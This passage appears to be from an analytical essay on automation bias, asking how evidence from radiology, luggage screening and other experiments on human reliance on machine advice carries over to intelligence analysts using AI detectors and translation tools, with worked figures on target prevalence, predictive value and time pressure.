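The task matters too, even within radiology. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compared nine readers' assessments of brain scans with and without AI, including scans on which the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there. On those scans, the false flags cut the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

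With the invented hospital's mix of staff, those results give an average loss of 12 percentage points. The mammography results give 47, the difference between about 81% accuracy with correct suggestions and 34% with wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because the aneurysm study compared readers with their own unaided work. But someone with only one of the studies would have had no reason to expect such a different result from the other. If the numbers differ this much between two kinds of scan, they are unlikely to hold for satellite images.

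Some modifiers never varied in the experiment. Egami and Hartman give the example of a campaign to raise voter turnout, tested only in a district where one party was sure to win. The results include no close races, so reweighting them cannot show the campaign's effect in one. The mammography experiment has the same limitation for intelligence work, where targets may be far rarer, deadlines tighter, feedback slower, review more layered and adversaries deceptive. Transferring the effect size anyway means assuming that the setting matters only through features that someone has measured and adjusted for. Egami and Hartman point out that no randomised design can guarantee this, so the case for it has to come from knowledge of the two settings.

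Weighting is also harder when the tool changes the modifier. Trust is a likely example, since people who trust a tool more may check it less, but using the tool also changes how much they trust it. An agency that surveyed its analysts before installing a detector would therefore weight the findings by the wrong levels of trust. Pearl and Bareinboim correct for this by using the distribution of the modifier under the treatment, which here is the distribution of trust among analysts once they are working with the detector.

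### The comparison with medicine

In *Improving Intelligence Analysis by Looking to the Medical Profession* (2005), Stephen Marrin and Jonathan Clemente argued that intelligence agencies might learn from medical practice because physicians and analysts reason alike, testing competing explanations against incomplete evidence. Their argument does not require exact numbers to carry over from medicine.

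A missile unit that learns which features a detector uses can change its camouflage to mislead analysts. Patients do not usually plan to mislead their doctors, though some lie about things like how much they drink, and a tumour does not change its appearance when a hospital adopts new software.

The presence of an adversary is a stronger reason to doubt that the size of an effect carries over than to doubt that its mechanism does. An opponent who chooses when and where the machine fails can make its failures more frequent and harder to catch than those in a hospital. But an analyst's eyes presumably still go to the box on the screen whether the object inside it is a launcher, a fuel truck or a decoy. The objection also matters less for much analytic work, such as translating a provincial newspaper, where nobody prepared the material with a foreign intelligence service in mind.

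Marrin and Clemente's comparison leaves a different gap, because two professions can reason alike and still differ in the factors that determine how much a wrong machine output harms their work. The same problem arises between medical specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, acknowledges that its experimental evidence on automation bias comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. No comparable experiment had given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan, so the review presents its conclusions for them as extrapolation. Applying findings from radiology to intelligence analysis requires considerably more extrapolation.

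### Experts doing their own work

Analysts are professional specialists, while many participants in automation-bias experiments are students or people recruited online. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at whether this difference could explain why studies of AI assistance disagree. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.

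Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who did tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had participants with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three gave experts a task that matched their real work, and these found "much weaker evidence" of automation bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also had experts doing matching tasks. (The count is slightly off, since five, two and three make ten, and the list of nine includes one study twice.)

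Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and nothing happens to them if a stranger's risk score is wrong. If that is right, experiments with crowd workers overstate how far a working analyst would follow a bad recommendation.

The explanation is plausible, but there are only seven studies with matching tasks, and they have little in common. One examined how ophthalmologists perceived ways to reduce anchoring on AI advice, and another had usability evaluators work with a chatbot. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked for predictions, which are harder than judgments about the present, so task difficulty might account for some of the difference. Ziadeh and Knoche could not check this properly, because only one study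 reported how complex its task was.

*Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson, 2025) shows why such a tally is hard to interpret. Two studies can disagree because the effect differs between settings or because the researchers compared or measured different things. Only studies with essentially the same design can separate these explanations. Adding studies with mismatched designs reduces random error but can make the explanations harder to tell apart.

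Expertise and a familiar task may well reduce automation bias on average, but they do not guarantee that it will be small. The radiologists in the mammography experiment and the British screening readers were experts doing a version of their own job, and wrong suggestions heavily affected both groups. By contrast, false flags did not change how many scans the very experienced aneurysm readers rated as unremarkable.

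The survey's two suggested influences have opposite effects on intelligence analysts. Analysts have professional reasons to check a recommendation, which should reduce over-reliance. But when they judge what a foreign government will do next, they are predicting from incomplete evidence, the kind of task on which Ziadeh and Knoche expect people to rely on AI most.

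## How rare the target is and how rarely the machine errs

Most of the experiments with wrong advice gave people plenty of targets to find and plenty of machine errors to catch. Real searches tend to have few of either. In North American breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), and missile sites are much rarer than that in satellite imagery. A good detector may also go for weeks without missing anything. Rare targets and rare machine errors can both lead people to overlook things.

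### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with untrained volunteers, who looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did (reported in Kunar 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

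Two changes in behaviour seem to explain most of this. People stop searching sooner, so they make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target. They also raise their criterion, demanding stronger evidence before they report a target. People do sometimes get into a rhythm of pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake. Some researchers suggested this as the explanation instead, but the effect persists when participants can correct their slips.

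Some of the extra caution is sensible. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, an observer should answer "target" only when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the target prevalence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the observer's impression points to a target. The term (1 − p)/p is 1 when half the cases are targets and 99 when one in 100 is. The observer should therefore require a likelihood ratio 99 times as high at 1% prevalence as at 50%, unless misses have also become more harmful. Because this stricter threshold leads to more misses, missing more targets when they are rare is not necessarily a failing.

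### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts show the effect in their own work. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under fictitious names, into the normal screening work of an urban hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to only one of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part, none of whom reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this stage ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

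| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms called abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity index (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows are not in the paper. They come from putting its pooled error rates into the formulas for d′ and c. For the clinic:

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37

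c = −½ [0.524 − 0.842] = 0.16

The criterion moved in the expected direction. In the laboratory the radiologists leaned towards calling a mammogram abnormal, and in the clinic they leaned slightly towards calling it normal. But d′ also fell, and this explains more of the extra misses than the criterion shift does. If only the criterion had changed, a false alarm rate of 20% would have gone with a miss rate of about 17%, not 30%. The remaining extra misses could come from radiologists ending their searches early, or from something else about the clinic. This division between the two causes is rough, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant and pooling readers with different criteria lowers d′ by itself.

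The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. False alarms in the laboratory did not lead to biopsies, which may have made the radiologists more willing to raise them. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated with what seemed to be real patients. They say they could not run a cleaner comparison because clinicians would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and laboratory readers at 1% prevalence would have to read thousands of normal mammograms.

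The experiment with volunteers is useful because it varied prevalence without also changing the setting from clinic to laboratory. Wolfe also reports similar effects in cytologists reading cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners. It would be surprising if imagery analysts were exempt. The number of extra targets they would miss is much less certain, because the estimate is imprecise even for radiologists. The clinic's result rests on 50 cancers, each read once, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

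The 15 cancers that the clinic missed were visible. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The radiologists also did not overreact to rarity. By the cost formula, a reader who starts with the laboratory d′ and criterion, and whose weighting of misses against false alarms stays fixed, should raise c by ln(99)/1.79, or about 2.6, when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. That reader would then miss more than nine cancers in ten. The radiologists raised c by only 0.44, presumably because they know how much harm a missed cancer does. An analyst looking for nuclear missiles may limit the increase for the same reason, while an analyst counting lorries may not.

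### Wrong and missing cues

The mammograms in the hospital study carried marks from detection software, but Evans and colleagues did not report marked and unmarked cancers separately. Kunar looked at this directly in two experiments, each with 20 students who had no training in reading mammograms. In each condition a student judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in. The software drew a red box around 60 of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also drew a box on 225 of the 900 normal mammograms.

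The students missed fewest cancers when the box was in the right place and most when there was no box. Boxes on normal mammograms led to more false alarms. The students were right to want more evidence before reporting a cancer on an unmarked mammogram, which had about a 3% chance of containing one, compared with 10% for the whole set. The experiment had no condition in which they worked unaided, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was bias. Kunar cites earlier experiments that included such a condition, and in those, wrong or missing boxes greatly increased misses.

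The timing of the box also mattered. Students missed 29% of the cancers when the box appeared with the mammogram, but 21% when they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the box. False alarms did not rise significantly. When they answered first, students did miss more of the correctly marked cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answers. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* similarly concludes from Kunar's work and others' that wrong cues seem to do most harm when they appear at the start.

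In the other experiment, students could choose whether to see the software's opinion after answering, and they asked for it on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the opinion appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%) but raised far fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

The improvement from answering first is somewhat doubtful, because it came largely from images with a box in the wrong place, and the students only had to answer "present" or "absent", without pointing to the cancer. Their second look took about half a second. Some of them probably believed the wrong box and were marked correct without having seen the cancer, a problem Kunar acknowledges. An analyst who made the same mistake would report a launcher in the wrong field.

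In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with a written message beside the mammogram. Four groups of 36 to 39 students judged 300 images each, 30 of which showed a cancer. The software was right on 67% of images. Two groups saw a message only on suspect images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two also saw a message on the remaining images, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

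The students relied on the software more when every image carried a message, judging by the difference between how many flagged and unflagged cancers they missed. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspect images, and nothing on the others, missed the fewest cancers overall. One plausible explanation is that "Cancer Absent" gives people a reason to stop looking that a blank space does not. But the group that saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspect images missed more cancers with the message than without it, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

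None of the groups followed the software blindly. When it flagged a cancer, it was right only 18% of the time, whereas the students' own "cancer" answers were right 61% to 68% of the time on average. Warnings may help further, since *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that readers who knew about the software's drawbacks in advance relied on it less but still benefited from it.

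These results support the fairly modest prediction that analysts will be more likely to miss a launcher when a detector doesn't flag it, and that the design of the display will affect how much more likely. The effect sizes should not carry over, because the participants were students and a prevalence of 10% is about 30 times that of breast screening.

### What an alert is worth

Rarity also changes what a machine's output means, even if the machine stays the same. Take a detector with a hit rate (H) of 90% and a false alarm rate (F) of 5%. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is

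PPV = (p × H) / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

For 100,000 images, this gives:

| Prevalence | Targets | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Unflagged images per missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% | About 11 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 450 | 4,975 | 8% | About 1,900 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% | About 95,000 |

At 0.5% prevalence, the detector classifies 95% of images correctly, but 11 of every 12 alerts are false. An analyst who works through the alerts will soon learn to expect them to be false, and will also learn to assume that unflagged images are empty, because only one in 1,900 contains a target. Accurate experience of the same detector can therefore lead one person both to distrust its alerts and to neglect the images it doesn't flag. A questionnaire that asked for a single rating of trust would be hard to interpret.

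About 8% of the images the detector flags contain a target, compared with 0.05% of the unflagged ones. If the low-prevalence effect works here as it does in the experiments, analysts should miss a smaller share of the targets in the flagged images than they would in the unsorted set, and a larger share in the unflagged ones.

Neglecting the unflagged images may still be the right decision. At ten seconds an image, the alerts take 15 hours to review and contain 450 targets, or one for every two minutes of work. The unflagged images take about 263 hours and contain 50 targets, or one for every five hours. An agency wouldn't spend that time looking for lorries, but it might well do so for mobile nuclear missiles.

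### Searching for missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) gives real figures for a search of this kind. The software scanned about 88,640 km² of south-eastern China, cut into 19.7 million overlapping image patches, and reduced these to 2,079 candidate locations for people to accept or reject. The area contained 16 missile sites.

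Four novices took 42 minutes on average to review the candidates. Three students with several hundred hours of experience with satellite imagery took about 57 hours on average to search the same area without the software. The novices found 86% of the sites and the students found 85%. About 95% of the locations each group reported were real sites.

One site never reached the reviewers. The neural network had detected it with more than 99.99% confidence, but a later step discarded isolated detections. All three students searching by eye found the site, while all six people who used the software missed it, including two with more than 1,000 hours of experience. These omission errors weren't due to complacency, because the reviewers' task gave them no chance to look beyond the software's list.

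Real targets were also rare in the list the reviewers checked, making up only 15 of its 2,079 candidates. The two experienced reviewers and two of the novices accepted all 15, but another novice rejected four. This might be the low-prevalence effect, though one person's results are not enough to establish it. Marcum and colleagues noticed that people reviewing images quickly tend to repeat the same keystroke, much as laboratory volunteers do, and gave the reviewers a key for going back.

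In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched the same area again with a better network, then checked each candidate for smaller objects that belong to a missile site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles.

| Method | Candidates | Real sites among them | Share of candidates that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcum and colleagues | 2,079 | 15 | 0.7% |
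| Cannaday and colleagues, new network | 354 | 16 | 4.5% |
| With checks for smaller objects | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| With stricter checks | 26 | 15 | 58% |

The shortest list is the easiest to review, but it leaves out a real site. The list of 55 also probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of methods and reported the ones that did best on these 16 sites. They did not test human reviewers. They shortened the list because they worried about "error fatigue", in which analysts tire of false detections and turn against the software. They calculated that a detector that is 99% accurate on test images would still make 88,000 errors over 10,000 km².

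Searches for common objects are easier. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched 119,000 km² in two hours and detected 3,200 fracking wells, roughly one for every 37 km². The Chinese study area had one missile site for every 5,500 km². The GATR paper reports detection models that find over 90% of their targets, but with that hit rate the positive predictive value could be high or very low, depending on how common the target is.

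Test results can also be a poor guide to the false alarm rate in the field. At the threshold Marcum and colleagues used, their network wrongly flagged 1.6% of non-sites in testing but flagged only about 0.05% of all patches in the real search. The test images came from within a few kilometres of known missile sites, so they may have contained more look-alikes than the region as a whole. In another region, the false alarm rate could easily be higher in the field than in testing.

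Detectors have surely improved since 2020, but when targets are very rare, they need an extremely low false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a hit rate of 90%, a detector can wrongly flag no more than about one non-target in 11,000 if at least half its alerts are to be correct.

### When nobody knows the prevalence

Staff in a breast screening programme know roughly how many cancers to expect, and the number changes little from month to month. Intelligence agencies often lack such a figure. Marcum and colleagues began with an open-source list of 14 missile sites in their study area, and students searching by eye found two more, so one site in eight was missing from the list even though outsiders had already mapped the area.

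Prevalence also depends on what counts as a case. Eight of the ten map squares in the study area contained a missile site, a prevalence of 80%. Prevalence was about 1 in 4,000 for the image tiles that the software processed, each 1.28 km across, and about 1 in 85,000 for separate patches 256 metres across, about the size of a missile site. Positive predictive value has to be calculated from the prevalence among whatever the detector makes decisions about, but an analyst's behaviour probably depends on the prevalence among whatever the analyst looks at before deciding.

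The target category may also be vague. Crews move launchers between sites, take them on exercises or store them in nearby buildings, so a single picture often cannot show whether a missile site is active. Marcum and colleagues accepted a site if launch pads and related features formed a recognisable pattern, and called their decisions about what to include "necessarily subjective". An analyst who wants only active sites is looking for something rarer in the same pictures, and may not know how much rarer.

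Prevalence has no clear meaning when an analyst is judging whether a government intends to invade its neighbour, because one could count past invasions as a share of crises, of troop build-ups or of years and get a different answer each time. The low-prevalence effect may have some counterpart here, since an analyst who has seen many build-ups end peacefully might reasonably demand strong evidence before predicting war, but the visual search experiments do not test this.

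Prevalence can also change within days. If an army deploys and the share of images containing a launcher rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, the example detector's positive predictive value rises from 0.2% to 8%. An analyst who has spent months dismissing its alerts should now take them much more seriously, but may be slow to do so. Wolfe reports that most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory failed. A burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did seem to help when people did it before searching for rare targets. If habits from that kind of practice carry over, an analyst's habits from a quiet period may also carry over into a crisis. This is only an inference, but an agency could test it cheaply by changing the prevalence partway through an exercise.

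### A machine that hardly ever fails

Machine errors can be rare even in tasks that don't involve searching for a target. A translation tool, for example, may handle thousands of sentences correctly before it reverses the meaning of one. A detector can make one kind of error often and another rarely. If 0.5% of images contain a target, an analyst who uses the example detector on 500 images a day will see about 25 false alerts daily but only one missed target every four days. If 1 image in 10,000 contains a target, the misses will be about 200 working days apart.

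Because the clinical experiments include frequent planted errors, they cannot show how people handle a failure after a long run of success. Studies of people supervising automated systems come closer. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant kind were substantially worse at detecting failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind.

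*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested the extreme case, in which the automation failed only once. More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. This happened with a simple task and with a combination of complex tasks, but not with a single complex task, so having other work to do cannot be the whole explanation. The simple task may have bored participants, while the single complex task may have held their attention.

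Longer experience probably strengthens the effect. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute occasional over-reliance to the long period before highly reliable automation first fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* similarly argues that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. But making a tool less reliable would be a poor remedy. A study cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people working manually.

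People seem to have more trouble recovering from automation failures when the automation has been doing more of the work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* calls this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. With more automation, routine performance improves and workload drops, but people understand the situation less well and do worse when they have to take over. Software that drafts a judgment takes over more of an analyst's reasoning than software that draws a box around a vehicle, so if the pattern holds for intelligence work, analysts should find it harder to recover from the drafting software's errors. However, the evidence comes mostly from operators who had to resume control of a system, while an analyst can usually reopen the source reports at leisure.

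A more reliable tool can make people much worse at catching its errors and still leave fewer errors uncorrected. Skitka's cockpit aid mishandled 12 events in every 100, and the students using it responded wrongly to about half of those, leaving roughly six errors uncorrected. If an aid mishandled only one event in 100, people who never checked it could leave at most one error uncorrected.

That reasoning treats all errors as equally important, but an intelligence agency would not. A detector trained on known types of launcher may be most likely to miss a new type, which may be the type the agency cares about most. Such a miss is not inevitable. Marcum and colleagues' software found a missile site whose semicircular layout matched none of the other Chinese sites in their collection. But they could not have learned from an average error rate, however low, whether the software could find such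 a site.

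## Time pressure and workload

An analyst who knows that a tool makes mistakes still needs time to look for them. Studies of "time pressure" often don't distinguish between a short deadline for one decision, a queue of many decisions, and other tasks that compete for attention. Each can stop people from checking a machine's output, but for different reasons, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

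### Deadlines, queues and competing tasks

A short deadline limits what a person can look at before answering. A crew with one minute to deal with an engine fire has time for a ten-second check but not a two-minute one, however useful it would be. They may also rush the ten-second check and take in less.

Someone working through a queue doesn't have to finish any particular item quickly, but time spent on one leaves less for the others. For example, a radiologist with 100 mammograms to read by evening could spend ten minutes on any one of them, but not on all 100.

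Competing tasks can draw attention away from the machine entirely. Students in Skitka's study who worked without the cockpit aid read the gauges while using the joystick, so there was enough time to do both. Students who had the aid and missed events were presumably looking elsewhere.

Real jobs mix these pressures. A cockpit emergency combines a short deadline with competing tasks, because someone has to keep flying the aircraft. A screening session is mainly a queue, though each case may also have a time limit. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control.

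Support to military targeting can involve all three. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that Maven got information to US commanders in minutes instead of hours or days during the war against Iran. Before that, an Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with only about twenty. Each of the twenty was presumably responsible for far more machine output. How long people spend on each target is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review suggestions from Lavender, a targeting system used in Gaza, were probably wrong.

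The deadline for a long written assessment may be weeks away, so it seldom rules out any particular check. The pressure comes from the backlog of reading. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a "critical mismatch" between the volume of data and the number of analysts available.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a machine's output pays when

machine error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

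Suppose a translation tool gets 2% of important sentences wrong, a check catches 70% of the errors, and an uncaught error does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of the analyst's time. Then

0.02 × 0.70 × 100 minutes = 1.4 minutes

A one-minute check is worth making, but a five-minute check would be worthwhile only if an uncaught error wasted about six hours. The calculation should also use the error rate for outputs similar to the one the analyst is reviewing. If an odd phrase raises the chance of an error from 2% to 20%, the same calculation justifies up to 14 minutes of checking.

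A deadline affects both sides of this rule. A check that delays the answer until it is too late to use removes all of the answer's value, and a hurried check catches fewer errors. If a hurried check caught only 20% of errors, it would be worth 24 seconds in the example.

Checking is harder to justify when other items are waiting. If there is more work than the analyst can ever finish, each minute of checking is a minute not spent on the next item. If that minute would have prevented harm worth three minutes, the analyst can justify only 28 seconds of checking per sentence, even though the tool is no more accurate and its errors do no less harm. If the analyst will eventually reach every item, checking delays the waiting items instead, so with 30 in the queue, a one-minute check makes all 30 a minute later.

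The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, the software was correct on 92.3% of pairs, but people who could overrule it were correct on only 79%, so they must have rejected many correct answers. If checking leads the translation analyst to introduce errors into 1% of the correct sentences, and each new error does as much harm as an existing one, the expected harm is 0.98 minutes. That leaves about 25 seconds of the original 1.4 minutes.

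By this reasoning, an analyst who checks less when busy is not necessarily complacent. People seem to follow something like the rule in practice. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some also described lapses they had not noticed at the time, and the rule is little help to someone who never thinks of checking.

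### Other tasks in the way

Researchers on complacency have studied competing tasks longer than any other pressure. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, for example, the people who missed failures of the automated engine monitoring were also steering and managing fuel by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency affected experts as well as beginners and that simple practice did not remove it.

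Other tasks do not always have this effect. For instance, interruptions made no significant difference in the electronic prescribing experiment. Aubreville's team notes that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify. Missed failures don't prove complacency, because it makes sense to look at the engines less if they almost never fail and the steering needs constant attention.

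The finding should apply to an analyst who watches live drone video while answering messages, because a vehicle may leave the picture before the analyst looks back. It applies less well to an analyst who sets aside a machine-written summary to answer an urgent request, because the summary and its sources will still be available afterward.

### Advice under a timer

Experiments that shorten the time for a single decision have given mixed results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when it was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller with a similar outcome, in which time pressure corrected a tendency to rely too little on a highly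 reliable aid. People with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it did alone, while people under pressure followed it and did at least as well as the aid.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) examined wrong advice separately from right advice. Online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw one countdown for the whole session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per alien, so the experiment combined a deadline with a queue.

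The larger of two experiments had 316 participants, each of whom worked either with timers throughout or without them. A second-best medicine earned half credit.

| | Faulty advice followed, no timers | Faulty advice followed, timers | Score, no timers | Score, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at the start | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
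| No advice | | | 66% | 51% |

Timers significantly increased reliance on faulty advice shown at the start. They also made the advice more valuable, because people without it did much worse under time pressure. Advice at the start added 11 points to the score without timers and 23 points with them. The figures for faulty advice include second-best medicines, which still earned half credit. People under pressure had good reason to rely on the AI more, even though doing so led them into more errors.

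The other experiment, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Reliance on faulty advice shown at the start was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. But the comparison was poor because people who had worked with timers kept working quickly without them. They may just have learned to do the puzzles faster. If analysts do the same, though, habits from a week of crisis could persist after it ends, when they have time to check again.

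Less time can also make people ignore advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier studies that seem to conflict. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to adjust enough when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after people had answered, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. In both studies, people in a hurry may have stayed closer to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

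Mastrianni and colleagues had 35 clinicians decide whether injured children in 12 written scenarios needed a transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians were more likely to be right when AI gave them a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support, although some recommendations were wrong. The recommendation came at the end, when many clinicians had already formed a view. All the decisions had a time limit, so the result shows that advice can help experts under time pressure, but not how time pressure changed their use of it.

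In a more serious case of rejected advice, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An agency that worried only about automation bias might train crews to distrust their systems and so make this kind of error more likely.

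Several experiments found that time pressure hurt performance without clearly increasing over-reliance. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 novices searched X-rays of bags for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. They worked half the time with an aid that was 85% accurate. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and the difference came mostly from extra misses. The experimenters counted running out of time as answering "no target", which probably accounts for some of the misses. The aid slightly reduced accuracy overall, but this effect did not depend significantly on the time limit. People with the aid also ended their searches of bags without weapons sooner. People with 5 seconds were, on average, slightly less accurate than the aid, so they might have done better by relying on it more.

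In two similar experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2022) allowed people 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, less time reduced performance with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, less time reduced performance only for people without the aid. This seems to favour advice after a first look, whereas the alien puzzles suggest that advice at the start is better for speed. An agency choosing between the two would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to save time.

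Hua and colleagues' 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, said whether each pair showed the same person, and then saw the software's answer. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after 2 seconds of viewing, compared with 14.8% after 10 seconds. They did not accept significantly more of the software's errors, but the software made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. The faces disappeared before the software's answer arrived, so participants could not look again. The experiment therefore tested what people do when their own evidence is weak, not whether they skip a check they could have made.

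The pathology experts studied by Aubreville's team had a time limit on half of their 20 images. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgments more often under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger. This comparison rests on about 39 cases (7% of 560 assisted estimates), divided between the two conditions. The experts also gave the AI's estimates more weight under the limit, which was not necessarily a mistake, because their own estimates were worse when they were short of time.

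### Ten analysts and a rocket failure

None of these experiments resembles writing an assessment from a large set of documents. Patterson, Roth and Woods observed that kind of work in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (2001). Ten professional intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years' experience, had to explain why the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 and what the consequences were. Each had three to four hours, a database of about 2,000 documents and a keyword search tool, but no AI. None was a specialist on the subject.

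Patterson and colleagues analysed eight of the ten sessions, excluding one analyst who had investigated a different satellite failure and another who refused to continue without a printer. Each of the eight remaining analysts narrowed the search to between 22 and 419 documents, opened between 4 and 29, and relied heavily on no more than four. Every analyst unknowingly missed some of the nine documents in the database that the researchers had identified as especially informative.

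| | Relied on at least one of the nine best documents | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 4 | 4 |
| Time spent | 68 to 96 minutes | 24 to 44 minutes |
| Documents opened | 14 to 29 | 4 to 12 |
| Inaccurate statements in the briefing | 0 | 6, by three analysts |

The evidence that persistence prevents errors is suggestive but thin. Even if errors were unrelated to which documents the analysts relied on, all three analysts who made them would fall in the same group about one time in seven. One analyst also spent only 27 minutes and made no inaccurate statements.

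It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the errors. The analysts stopped when they felt ready, apparently well before their time was up, and there was no comparison group without a deadline. One analyst stopped because he judged from the remaining titles that he would find nothing new.

The inaccurate statements came from assumptions, wrong reports and outdated reports. One analyst assumed insurance would cover the lost satellites, as it often does, but these were uninsured. Others repeated errors from documents they had read. Another said the satellite programme was over, as was expected the day after the explosion, but according to later reports all four satellites would be rebuilt. Patterson and colleagues think that confirming each fact in two independent, authoritative sources would probably catch the wrong assumptions and wrong reports. It would not catch outdated information,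 because two good sources can both be out of date.

The analysts knew how to cross-check sources. Some normally printed documents and highlighted each theme to see which sources agreed. They did little or none of this in the simulation, and said they tended to skip it at work too when busy. This is the most relevant finding for automation bias, even though the experiment involved no automated advice. If analysts skip cross-checking human reports when they are busy, they will probably skip it for machine-written summaries too.

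### Minutes for an image, weeks for an assessment

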